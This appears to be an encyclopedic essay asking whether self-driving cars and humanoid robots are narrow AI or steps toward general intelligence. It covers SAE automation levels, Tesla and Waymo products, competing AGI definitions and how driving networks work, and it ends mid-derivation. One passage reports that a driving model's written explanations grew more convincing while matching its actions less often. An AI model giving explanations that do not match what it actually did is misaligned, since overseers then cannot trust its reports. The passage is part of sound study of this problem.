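# Whether self-driving systems and humanoid robots are narrow AI or a step towards general intelligence

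## The machines and the claims in dispute

In self-driving cars and humanoid robots, artificial intelligence controls a moving body, and the people who build these machines disagree about what their success would prove. In early March 2026, Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, wrote that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and probably the first to make it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form". Ekpotu (2026), in *Elon Musk*, took this as a reference to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks such claims rest on a common mistake: people see a machine perform one task well and assume it has the general competence they would expect of a person who performed it.

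A narrow AI system, such as a chess program, is competent at only one task or a small family of tasks. An AGI system has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, including tasks new to it, though exact definitions differ. Musk typically uses "AGI" to mean technology smarter than the smartest human, according to Molla (2026) in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*, so his forecast for Tesla is a stronger claim than it would be under the usual definition.

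Brooks has long worked in the industry he criticises. He directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and began building humanoids with his research group in 1992. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), a later company of his, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories between 2012 and 2018. One of them, in Oregon, had logged 35,236 hours when it went out of service in late 2025. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and he has scored himself against it every New Year since, which makes his claims easier to check than those of most people in this debate.

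### The levels of driving automation

Much of the confusion about self-driving cars starts with what companies call them. Tesla alone has offered systems named Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Robotaxi, and only Robotaxi can let everyone in the car ignore the road. The usual remedy is the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, the standards body for vehicle engineering.

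| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car | An ordinary car with a blind-spot alert |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system controls speed or steering; the human does the rest | Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control |
| 2 | Partial automation | The system controls both speed and steering; the human watches the road throughout | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) |
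| 3 | Conditional automation | The system does all the driving in certain conditions; the human must take over on request | A feature that drives in motorway jams while the driver reads |
| 4 | High automation | The system does all the driving in certain conditions and needs no human to take over | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Full automation | The system does all the driving wherever a human driver could manage | None |

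The scale tracks responsibility, though people often misread it as a scale of skill. At level 2 the driver must be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At level 3 the maker allows the driver to look away until the system signals them to take over. A level 2 system that can drive through a city centre may therefore be far more capable than a level 3 system that only follows the car in front through a motorway jam.

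Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that a level applies to a feature rather than a vehicle, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same Tesla Model Y is at level 2 when its owner uses FSD (Supervised) and, by SAE's definitions, at level 4 when Tesla operates it as a taxi with nobody responsible for watching the road.

Systems at levels 4 and 5 don't need a human driver. They differ in their operating domain (SAE's term is "operational design domain"), meaning the conditions, such as weather, for which the makers designed the system. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and roadways among the things that can limit the domain. A level 4 system works only within such limits, whereas a level 5 system must cope with "all roadway and environmental conditions that can be managed by a human driver", in the older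 SAE wording that Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces.

So "level 4" on its own indicates almost nothing about how much a car can do. Tesla's operating area has grown and Waymo's has shrunk without either company's SAE level changing. Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a zone of roughly 20 square miles, and by 2 December 2026 the zone covered 690, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Waymo suspended motorway rides in every market in November 2026 after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's motorways, as Bulgaria's Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

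The jump to level 5 brings general intelligence into the discussion of cars. Robocars Wiki describes level 5 as a somewhat science-fictional goal and mentions speculation that it requires human-level intelligence. It also gives a commercial reason for the empty last row of the table: a company would have to certify its cars for all sorts of seldom-driven roads and conditions, which may not be profitable for a long time. The absence of a level 5 car is therefore weak evidence that driving everywhere is beyond narrow AI, since companies may just lack a commercial reason to develop one.

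### The products at the end of 2026

Autopilot is the oldest Tesla driving-system name still in common use, but Tesla has stopped selling it in the United States and Canada. It combined cruise control, which matches the speed of the car ahead, with Autosteer, which holds the car in its lane. Electrek (2026) reported in January that new cars would come with only the cruise control, after nearly seven years in which every Tesla had both. Buyers who want Autosteer must now subscribe to FSD (Supervised), CBT News reported, while existing owners keep the features that came with their cars, according to Carscoops. Autopilot never did more than level 2 driving, so it does not count as a self-driving system.

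FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, is the driving software Tesla sells to its customers. It steers, brakes and accelerates along a route, but the driver must watch the road at all times. Version 15 began to reach US customers on 21 November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He also predicted that unsupervised FSD, which would not require the owner to watch the road, would work worldwide in 2027, subject to government approval. No Tesla owner had it at the time.

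Robotaxi, Tesla's own taxi service, runs on related software, and Tesla takes the responsibility that an FSD customer would carry. Human attendants rode in the cars at first, but Tesla removed them in Austin in January 2026, according to Mynet Finans' *Tesla'dan sürücüsüz ulaşımda yeni adım! Bir şehir daha eklendi* (2026). Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reported that by late November the service operated in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with supervising drivers. Tesla has no permit for driverless commercial rides in California.

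Brooks wrote in his January scorecard that Tesla had put up a facade of a service and was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Eleven months later, the public can hail Tesla's taxis in eight cities, which makes the service hard to call a facade. Most of it was still very small in early November, when Mynet Finans cited Robotaxi Tracker figures of 24 cars in Fort Worth and five in Miami, against more than 400 on the register in Austin. Brooks's argument about performance and competence does not depend on his forecast, since the cars in a real taxi service may still be narrow AI.

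The Cybercab is a two-seat vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. Public rides began in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla announced Miami for 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Musk said at the annual meeting that Tesla would sell "a few" to private buyers that month. Private sales are held up because the software that would let owners remotely move a stuck car, as Tesla's staff currently do, is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

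Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 markets by December. Earlier in the year the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The cars sometimes send a request to a person in a control centre, who looks at the camera images and tells the car how to proceed. This remote assistance is compatible with level 4 because nobody at the centre watches the road continuously for the car. Brooks still counts it against the companies, because he considers a car that needs remote staff only partly autonomous, whatever the passenger sees.

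A humanoid is a roughly human-shaped robot with a torso, two arms with some kind of hands, and usually legs. Brooks's factory robots had no legs, and he expects the meaning of "humanoid" to broaden further as companies put their robots on wheels. Optimus has legs and five-fingered hands, and Tesla intends it to do many kinds of work. Tesla announced in its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2026 that it had started production at its factory in Fremont, California, on a line with capacity for a million robots a year. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla plans to start delivering Optimus to outside companies at the end of 2027 for dangerous, repetitive and round-the-clock jobs.

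These facts are about manufacturing and don't show what the robot can do. ETV Bharat's *Tesla ਨੇ ਰੋਬੋਟ ਦਾ ਉਤਪਾਦਨ ਕੀਤਾ ਸ਼ੁਰੂ* (2026) reported that Musk told investors much work remained before Optimus could do many different tasks on its own. At the December meeting, he said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. Unlike the Waymo and Tesla taxis, Optimus has no public record of doing its job among strangers.

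### Three questions in one argument

When Musk and his critics argue about whether Tesla is "building AGI", they are usually arguing about three things at once.

One dispute is whether present systems are already general. Molla says that neither Tesla's driving software nor Optimus exhibits anything resembling general intelligence, and the status of the products gives little reason to disagree. FSD (Supervised) drives cars and needs a human to watch it. Musk's March 2026 post does not contradict her, since he wrote that Tesla *will* make AGI. He has made bolder claims at other times; Ekpotu recalls him saying in 2023 that the company had cracked "some aspects of AGI". Whether a system can have some aspects of generality and lack others depends on how generality is defined, and much of the dispute over today's machines is about that definition.

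Another disputed question is whether driving *everywhere* would take general intelligence. This question concerns level 5, or something close to it, so observing a taxi in Austin can't settle it. If the rare and strange situations on the road require a human's broad understanding of the world, a car that handled all of them would have to be something like an AGI, and Musk's prediction of unsupervised driving worldwide in 2027 would be close to a prediction of AGI that year. If enough driving data and good engineering can cover those situations, a car could drive every road on Earth and still be narrow AI, like a chess program.

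Musk seems inclined to think that driving is the smaller problem. In November he wrote that Tesla's next computer, AI5, would go into Optimus while the cars stayed with the current AI4, which he called "enough to solve superhuman driving". Computing power is only a rough measure of intelligence, and he may have had costs or supply in mind. But the statement is odd if he believes that a car must be generally intelligent to drive well.

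Musk's claim depends on whether *building* these machines leads to general intelligence, even if the machines themselves are narrow. Methods developed for cars might carry over to robots, and from robots to much else. Tesla does reuse some of its work in this way. According to the release notes for version 15, FSD, Robotaxi and Optimus now share a vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into a form the rest can use. Sharing an encoder does not show that practice at driving makes a robot better with its hands. Tesla's plans also suggest a limit to what the cars can contribute. Musk told investors that Optimus, unlike the cars, has no fleet from which to gather training data, and the company intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to make up for it.

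Evidence on one of these matters may have no bearing on the others. If a self-driving system drove on every American road for a year without a crash, that would show that it can drive very well, but not that the same network could learn to cook. If an Optimus robot learned to cook sooner because its network had first learned to drive, that would support Musk's route to AGI, even if no Tesla ever reached level 5.

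## What makes a system narrow or general

Almost everyone would call a self-driving car narrow if it drove better than every human on every road but could do nothing else and learned nothing after it left the factory. No such car exists, but it is a useful test case for the published definitions of general intelligence, which would give it very different ratings. The definitions differ on whether physical tasks count, and on whether intelligence is skill at tasks or the ability to acquire new skills.

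### Whether driving and housework count

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality, using SAE's driving levels as a model. At level 1, a system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms every human. A system is rated narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills.

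The imaginary car ranks at the top for performance and at the bottom for generality, which makes it a "Superhuman Narrow AI", in the same cell as the chess program Stockfish. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that real cars at SAE level 5 would probably be narrow AI of level 4 or 5. They put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 in the general column because those chatbots could do a great many things, but most of them only about as well as an unskilled person.

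The general column covers only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues think that physical ability makes a system more general, but that an AGI does not need it. A household robot that could do every chore in any home but could not write a letter would fit neither column well. It would be too versatile for the narrow column's "clearly scoped" set of tasks, and it would lack the non-physical range that the general column requires.

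Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, exclude the body more firmly. They define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and score it with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, each count for 10% of the score. Motor skill and touch count for nothing, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the psychological theory they started from lists 16 broad human abilities, including tactile, kinaesthetic and psychomotor ones, and they left out six that are physical or sensory.

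The imaginary car would do very badly on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Full marks for visual perception (4%), scanning a scene (1%) and two kinds of reaction time (1% each) would give it only 7%, and it would lose some of the perception marks because it can't write captions for images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% when they assessed it in 2025.

"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "Replacement AI" for AI that performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. If Optimus became the versatile worker that Tesla intends, it would be a large step towards Replacement AI, but its manual skill would not raise its AGI score.

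OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Read literally, the definition includes the work of cooks, builders and drivers, so robots would matter a great deal. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The imaginary car would not qualify under either reading, because driving is only a small part of the economy's work. FSD (Supervised) also does not meet the "highly autonomous" requirement.

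The economic definition can also lead people to treat income as evidence of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject the idea because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also earn billions. A robotaxi fleet could do the same and still be narrow. OpenAI seems to put less weight on the term AGI than it did in 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Our principles* still gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

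At the other extreme, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score in which sensorimotor ability counts for half and the average of four cognitive abilities (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) counts for the other half. A marker gives the system 0, 0.5 or 1 for each ability. If the imaginary car got full marks for sensorimotor ability, half marks for visual reasoning and zero for the other three, it would score 0.56. A bodiless chatbot with full marks in all four cognitive abilities would score 0.5, so the car would count as more general. But the score depends heavily on the single sensorimotor mark. A stricter marker might give the car only 0.5 for it, since the car can't pick up a cup, and the total would drop to 0.31.

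The best-known test that requires a body is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including a harder version in which the machine must work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. (He later co-wrote a definition of AGI with Hendrycks and colleagues that includes no physical tasks.) Such tests are attractive because kitchens vary in ways nobody can list in advance. The machine has to find the cups, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker and cope when the milk has run out.

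A coffee test measures both knowing what to do and being able to do it. A chatbot that can see through someone's phone might talk them through making the coffee, but it would still fail the test. A person who cannot use their arms would also fail, and nobody would think them less intelligent for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises a related worry about AGI as a goalpost: a system could be a national security concern yet not qualify as AGI because it "cannot fold clothes or drive cars".

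Passing a test would also be weak evidence that a system is general. Morris and colleagues say that failing some of Marcus's five tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all of them would show that it is. A robot that had practised in ten thousand kitchens might make excellent coffee in a new one and still be useless in a garage.

The case for leaving the body out of the definition therefore seems good, at least if the definition is meant to identify a kind of mind. Most definitions do leave it out. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid of Morris and colleagues, also uses human cognition as the standard to match. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition very close to Musk's usual one, which requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at all *cognitive* skills. If Musk accepts that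 restriction, no amount of driving or housework could by itself make a Tesla product an AGI.

Learning to drive or do housework could still help a system reach general intelligence. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need a body to acquire some of the knowledge of the world that cognitive tasks require, which would make embodiment critical to some paths to AGI. Musk's route to AGI could therefore be sound even under a definition that doesn't require physical abilities.

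### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Any list of tasks invites an argument about what belongs on it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this by counting every task that a computer could in principle set. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the system under test, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which measures how well the agent does there. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

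Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They regard following this principle as part of being intelligent, and the weighting gives higher scores to agents that do.

The imaginary car earns nearly all the available reward in a driving environment. But if that environment took just 100 bits more to describe than a coin-guessing game, its weight would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times smaller, and a realistic road with traffic would need vastly more than 100 bits. The car earns little except by luck in environments that have nothing to do with driving, so its weighted total is tiny.

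Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It excelled at one complicated task, but a change in the rules of chess would have made it useless until its engineers modified it. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations. That program plays terrible chess, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. The simple program would rank above the superhuman car for the same reason.

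Physical skill counts in this definition, since Legg and Hutter allow an agent any sensors and actuators. But it adds little to the score, because a kitchen is no simpler to describe than a road. This result is strange, as most people would think a robot more general if it could cook. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter say that humans might not score very high compared to some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is not computable. The formula is more useful for stating precisely why a brilliant specialist is not general than for ranking real machines.

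Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill at all, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. For example, a program could store an enormous number of situations with the right action for each, and treat every new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game and be no better at anything else.

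His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public getting access to it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Suppose one car needs a billion miles of recorded driving to reach a given standard and another needs forty hours of lessons. They drive equally well, so they fall in the same cell of Morris and colleagues' grid, but the second learned far more efficiently, and Chollet would want to know what else it could learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that his standard is hard to meet by accumulating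 training data. Data from Tesla's huge fleet can therefore make its cars more skilful without making them more intelligent in his sense.

People find it counterintuitive that a skilled machine may lack general ability, because skill is good evidence of general ability in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it and could presumably have learned other things. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in some other way, and Brooks makes a similar point about robots.

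Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation, by which he means the ability to handle situations unlike those met before. Local generalisation is handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when a program trained on many photographs of cats and dogs classifies a new one. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain of activity, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in unfamiliar domains, and he thinks only humans and possibly other animals have it.

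Chollet's examples of broad generalisation are a level 5 car and a robot that can pass the coffee test. He therefore counts physical tasks, and would call such a car broad where Morris and colleagues would call it narrow. But if engineers had covered every oddity of the road with a rule or with thousands of recorded examples, the car would only be generalising locally. A passenger could not tell this from broad generalisation until something happened that neither the car nor its engineers had encountered before.

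*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence and questions whether the intuitive notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes Chollet's test for it, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, because they consist of abstract puzzles and a high score may show only an aptitude for puzzles of that type. A machine that learned slowly but mastered three hundred trades would also seem general to most people, however much data it had needed. Because a machine can have broad skills without learning quickly, or learn quickly without having broad skills, a definition based on only one of these qualities will misdescribe some machines.

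### Five properties

A single score can't show where a system is general and where it isn't. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging in Hendrycks and colleagues' test because excellence in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

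Driving systems and robots also need a profile, but it must cover more than mental abilities. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent receives observations, takes actions and pursues whatever the environment rewards, so a machine may be general in its range of inputs, its range of actions or the range of goals that someone can give it. Chollet's work suggests two more parts of the profile. One is the ability to learn something new after training and keep it, without engineers retraining the system. The other is transfer, the gain on one task, place or body from training on another.

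These properties vary independently. A robotaxi takes in highly varied street scenes but has only a few controls. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping program can learn a little in almost any environment but never becomes good at anything complicated. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. Transfer also does not require learning after training. A network may improve at one task by practising another during training, then never change again.

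The grades below are judgements about a typical machine of each kind. Individual products differ, and so may the next generation.

| Case | Range of inputs | Range of actions | Range of goals | Learning after training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping system | Low: lane markings, the car's own motion | Low: steering | None: always the same goal | None | None or very low |
| Robotaxi | Medium: whole street scenes, a destination | Low: steering, speed, signals | Low: many destinations, one kind of goal | None or very low on the road; engineers retrain it | Medium between streets; disputed beyond driving |
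| Humanoid running a fixed routine | Low: mainly balance and joint positions | Low in use, though the body could do much more | None: the routine is the goal | None | None or very low |
| Humanoid following spoken instructions | High: images, speech, its own posture | High: arms and hands, often legs | Medium: anything a person can say, but only some of it works | Low | Medium; varies by task, place and body |
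| Chatbot with no body | High: text, images, often sound | Medium: text, code, commands to software; nothing physical | High: almost any task that language can describe | Low: it can use what is in the conversation but retains little | High between tasks in language; none to a body it lacks |

The humanoid with the fixed routine is the case most likely to mislead an audience. It might do a backflip and look much more advanced than a lane-keeping system, but the two have nearly the same grades. The difference is in the humanoid's body, which could do many things with a more capable controller. People who see that body easily assume its current controller is just as versatile.

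The robotaxi's grade for goals depends on how one counts them. "Low" seems fairer than counting each of the hundred thousand addresses it can drive to as a separate goal, because the trips are all variations on one request. The same problem affects every claim about breadth, since driving can be one task or several hundred, depending on whether parking, merging and making way for an ambulance count separately. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks an AGI must master or what proportion of them, and they don't provide a benchmark for their grid.

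A chatbot's ability to learn is also hard to grade. It can play an invented game minutes after a user explains the rules, which looks like quick learning, but usually it is only holding the rules in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion", in which a large working memory compensates for missing long-term storage, and argue that it fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. A household robot could be tested in the same way, by showing it where the plates go on Monday and checking whether it still puts them there on Friday.

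There is no column for performance because a machine can do one thing extremely well and still get poor grades in every column, as the imaginary car does. There is none for autonomy either, because a system's autonomy doesn't show how general it is. A company might build an AGI and let it do nothing without human approval, as Morris and colleagues point out, while a thermostat can work alone for years. They do think that a general system must recognise when to ask for help, which complicates Brooks's complaint about remote assistance. A Waymo car that requests help from a person is less autonomous than one that never needs it, but recognising that it needs help is an ability that an AGI would need and that a lane-keeping system may lack entirely.

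### Narrowness by degrees

The superhuman car could gain new abilities one at a time. It could learn to drive lorries and buses, then forklifts, then boats. With an arm, it could load parcels, and later it could carry them upstairs and put the shopping away. It could then become able to learn a new warehouse from one tour. Most people would stop calling it narrow somewhere in this sequence, but they would not agree on where, and no single addition would turn it from a narrow system into a general one.

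According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary. They propose five levels instead, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "broad" column between "narrow" and "general" for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across multiple domains. The household robot that had no place in the original grid might fit there.

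Even human intelligence is general only over the tasks that humans care about. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest algorithms when the goal is the *longest* route. They can pack flat shapes together well, solid shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all. A machine doesn't have to be good at every conceivable problem to count as general, but somebody has to choose the range of problems, and people who choose different ranges may disagree about whether the same robot is general.

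Calling a machine "AGI-like" therefore conveys almost nothing unless the speaker says which property they mean. By the grades above, a humanoid that follows spoken instructions is more general than a chatbot in what it can do with its surroundings but less general in the goals it can take on. Which of them is closer to AGI depends on how much weight each property gets. A definition such as Hendrycks and colleagues' gives an answer only because it gives physical abilities no weight.

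The same ambiguity underlies the disagreement between Musk and Molla. If handling a wide variety of street scenes is one of the "aspects of AGI" that Musk claimed for Tesla, his claim is true of any competent robotaxi and not very interesting. Molla, who sees nothing general in Tesla's products, has a strong case on goals, since nobody can ask FSD to do anything except drive. Whether Tesla's cars are a route to AGI depends mostly on transfer, and much less on the range of scenes they handle or goals they accept.

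## How a self-driving system works and what it can do besides driving

A self-driving system turns sensor readings into steering, acceleration and braking many times a second. Engineers used to divide this job into stages and write separate software for each. Tesla has replaced the separate software with one large neural network, but the stages are still the easiest way to understand what the network has to do.

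### From pixels to steering

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a residential street, their leg first appears as a small patch of pixels in one of the self-driving car's cameras. A Tesla has seven or eight cameras of five megapixels each. Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.

Perception software turns these readings into a list of objects. The entry for the pedestrian gives a position in metres, a size, a heading and a label. The system then places every object in a model of the space around the car, often a top-down view with the car at the centre. The model must also include the lanes, the points where they split or merge, and the direction of traffic in each. It may record which parts of the space contain anything solid, so the car can avoid a fallen ladder even if the perception software has no label for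 ladders.

Next, the system predicts what everyone else will do over the next few seconds. The pedestrian may keep walking, stop or jump back, so a good prediction includes several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning software then compares possible paths for the car. A hand-written planner typically adds up penalties for each path, such as for passing close to the pedestrian, braking hard, crossing the centre line and losing time, and picks the path with the lowest total.

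Finally, control software turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose plans consist of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart. Each step specifies the car's acceleration and how tightly it turns. A car follows only the beginning of such a plan before a new one, based on newer images, replaces it.

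Separate stages make faults easier to find. If the car passes too close to the pedestrian, an engineer can check whether perception missed them or the planner gave them too little room. But *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Waymo, points out that engineers design the connections between stages for particular situations, and that these connections may work badly in new ones. If the list of objects can't represent "something may be moving behind that van", the planner can't slow down for it, even if the pixels contained a clue.

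### One network instead of many stages

End-to-end learning removes those connections by training one network to turn sensor input into actions. Tesla made this change in FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025).

One of Elluswamy's examples is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane. A planner normally needs a heavy penalty for entering the oncoming lane, but here the road ahead is clear and going around is obviously better. An engineer would have to specify how bad a puddle is compared with the risk of meeting another car, for every puddle depth and degree of visibility. He says driving is full of such small value judgements, and that a network can learn them from human drivers more easily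 than engineers can code them.

The drawback is the size of the learning problem. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from all the cameras, with the route and the car's own motion, would come to about two billion tokens (small units of data). The network has to turn these into about two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a false connection. His later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla's main remedy is to search its fleet's recordings for rare and informative situations, since most of what the cars record is uneventful motorway driving.

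Version 15 of Tesla's self-driving software, the current release, uses a model with three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to output driving actions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). A separate model with about one billion parameters draws the surroundings on the car's screen. The screen therefore doesn't show the internal state the car is driving from, although both models use the same encoded camera data.

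Tesla's engineers can still look for the cause of a mistake by prompting the driving network to output the objects, traffic lights and road edges in a scene, or to explain a decision in words. Elluswamy says that such outputs help guarantee the system's behaviour in rare situations. That seems too strong, because a network can produce a sensible explanation that doesn't match its action.

Cao and colleagues measured how often this happens in their own model, which writes a short explanation before each plan. After ordinary training on human examples, an automatic check found that the explanation and the planned movement agreed only 62% of the time. The check counted any explanation it couldn't interpret as a disagreement. Rewarding the model for good explanations alone raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but lowered agreement with the movement to 53%. When they also rewarded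 agreement, it rose to 85%. So explanations can become more convincing but less informative unless the model is also trained to act on them.

Waymo is more cautious about end-to-end learning. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road can't try again. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy says most of Tesla's competitors use modular systems that separate perception, planning and control.

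That description fits Waymo's current design poorly. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data, and outputs both explicit objects and embeddings, lists of numbers that carry information no label captures. The slow part, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text), handles unusual scenes. Waymo's slides show both parts feeding a third component that outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo has also adopted learning throughout, but it has kept some intermediate results that engineers and other software can check.

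### Why copying good drivers is not enough

The simplest way to train a driving policy is imitation learning. Engineers collect a large set $D$ of recorded moments, each consisting of what the sensors recorded, $o$, and what the human driver did, $a$. They then adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

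Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the network gives to the human's action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recordings. A moment adds about 0.1 to the total before averaging if the network gave the human's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training therefore makes the network more likely to do what the human did. Cao and colleagues use this objective but also require their network to reproduce a written explanation along with the action.

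The weakness of imitation is that the recordings show situations that human drivers got into, while the car will have to deal with situations that the network gets it into. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as the situation resembles the recordings. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number in a drive of $T$ steps would be $\varepsilon T$. But a mistake may take the car half a metre towards the kerb, where good drivers seldom go and the network has few examples to follow. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ produces $T - t + 1$ wrong steps, so the expected total is at most

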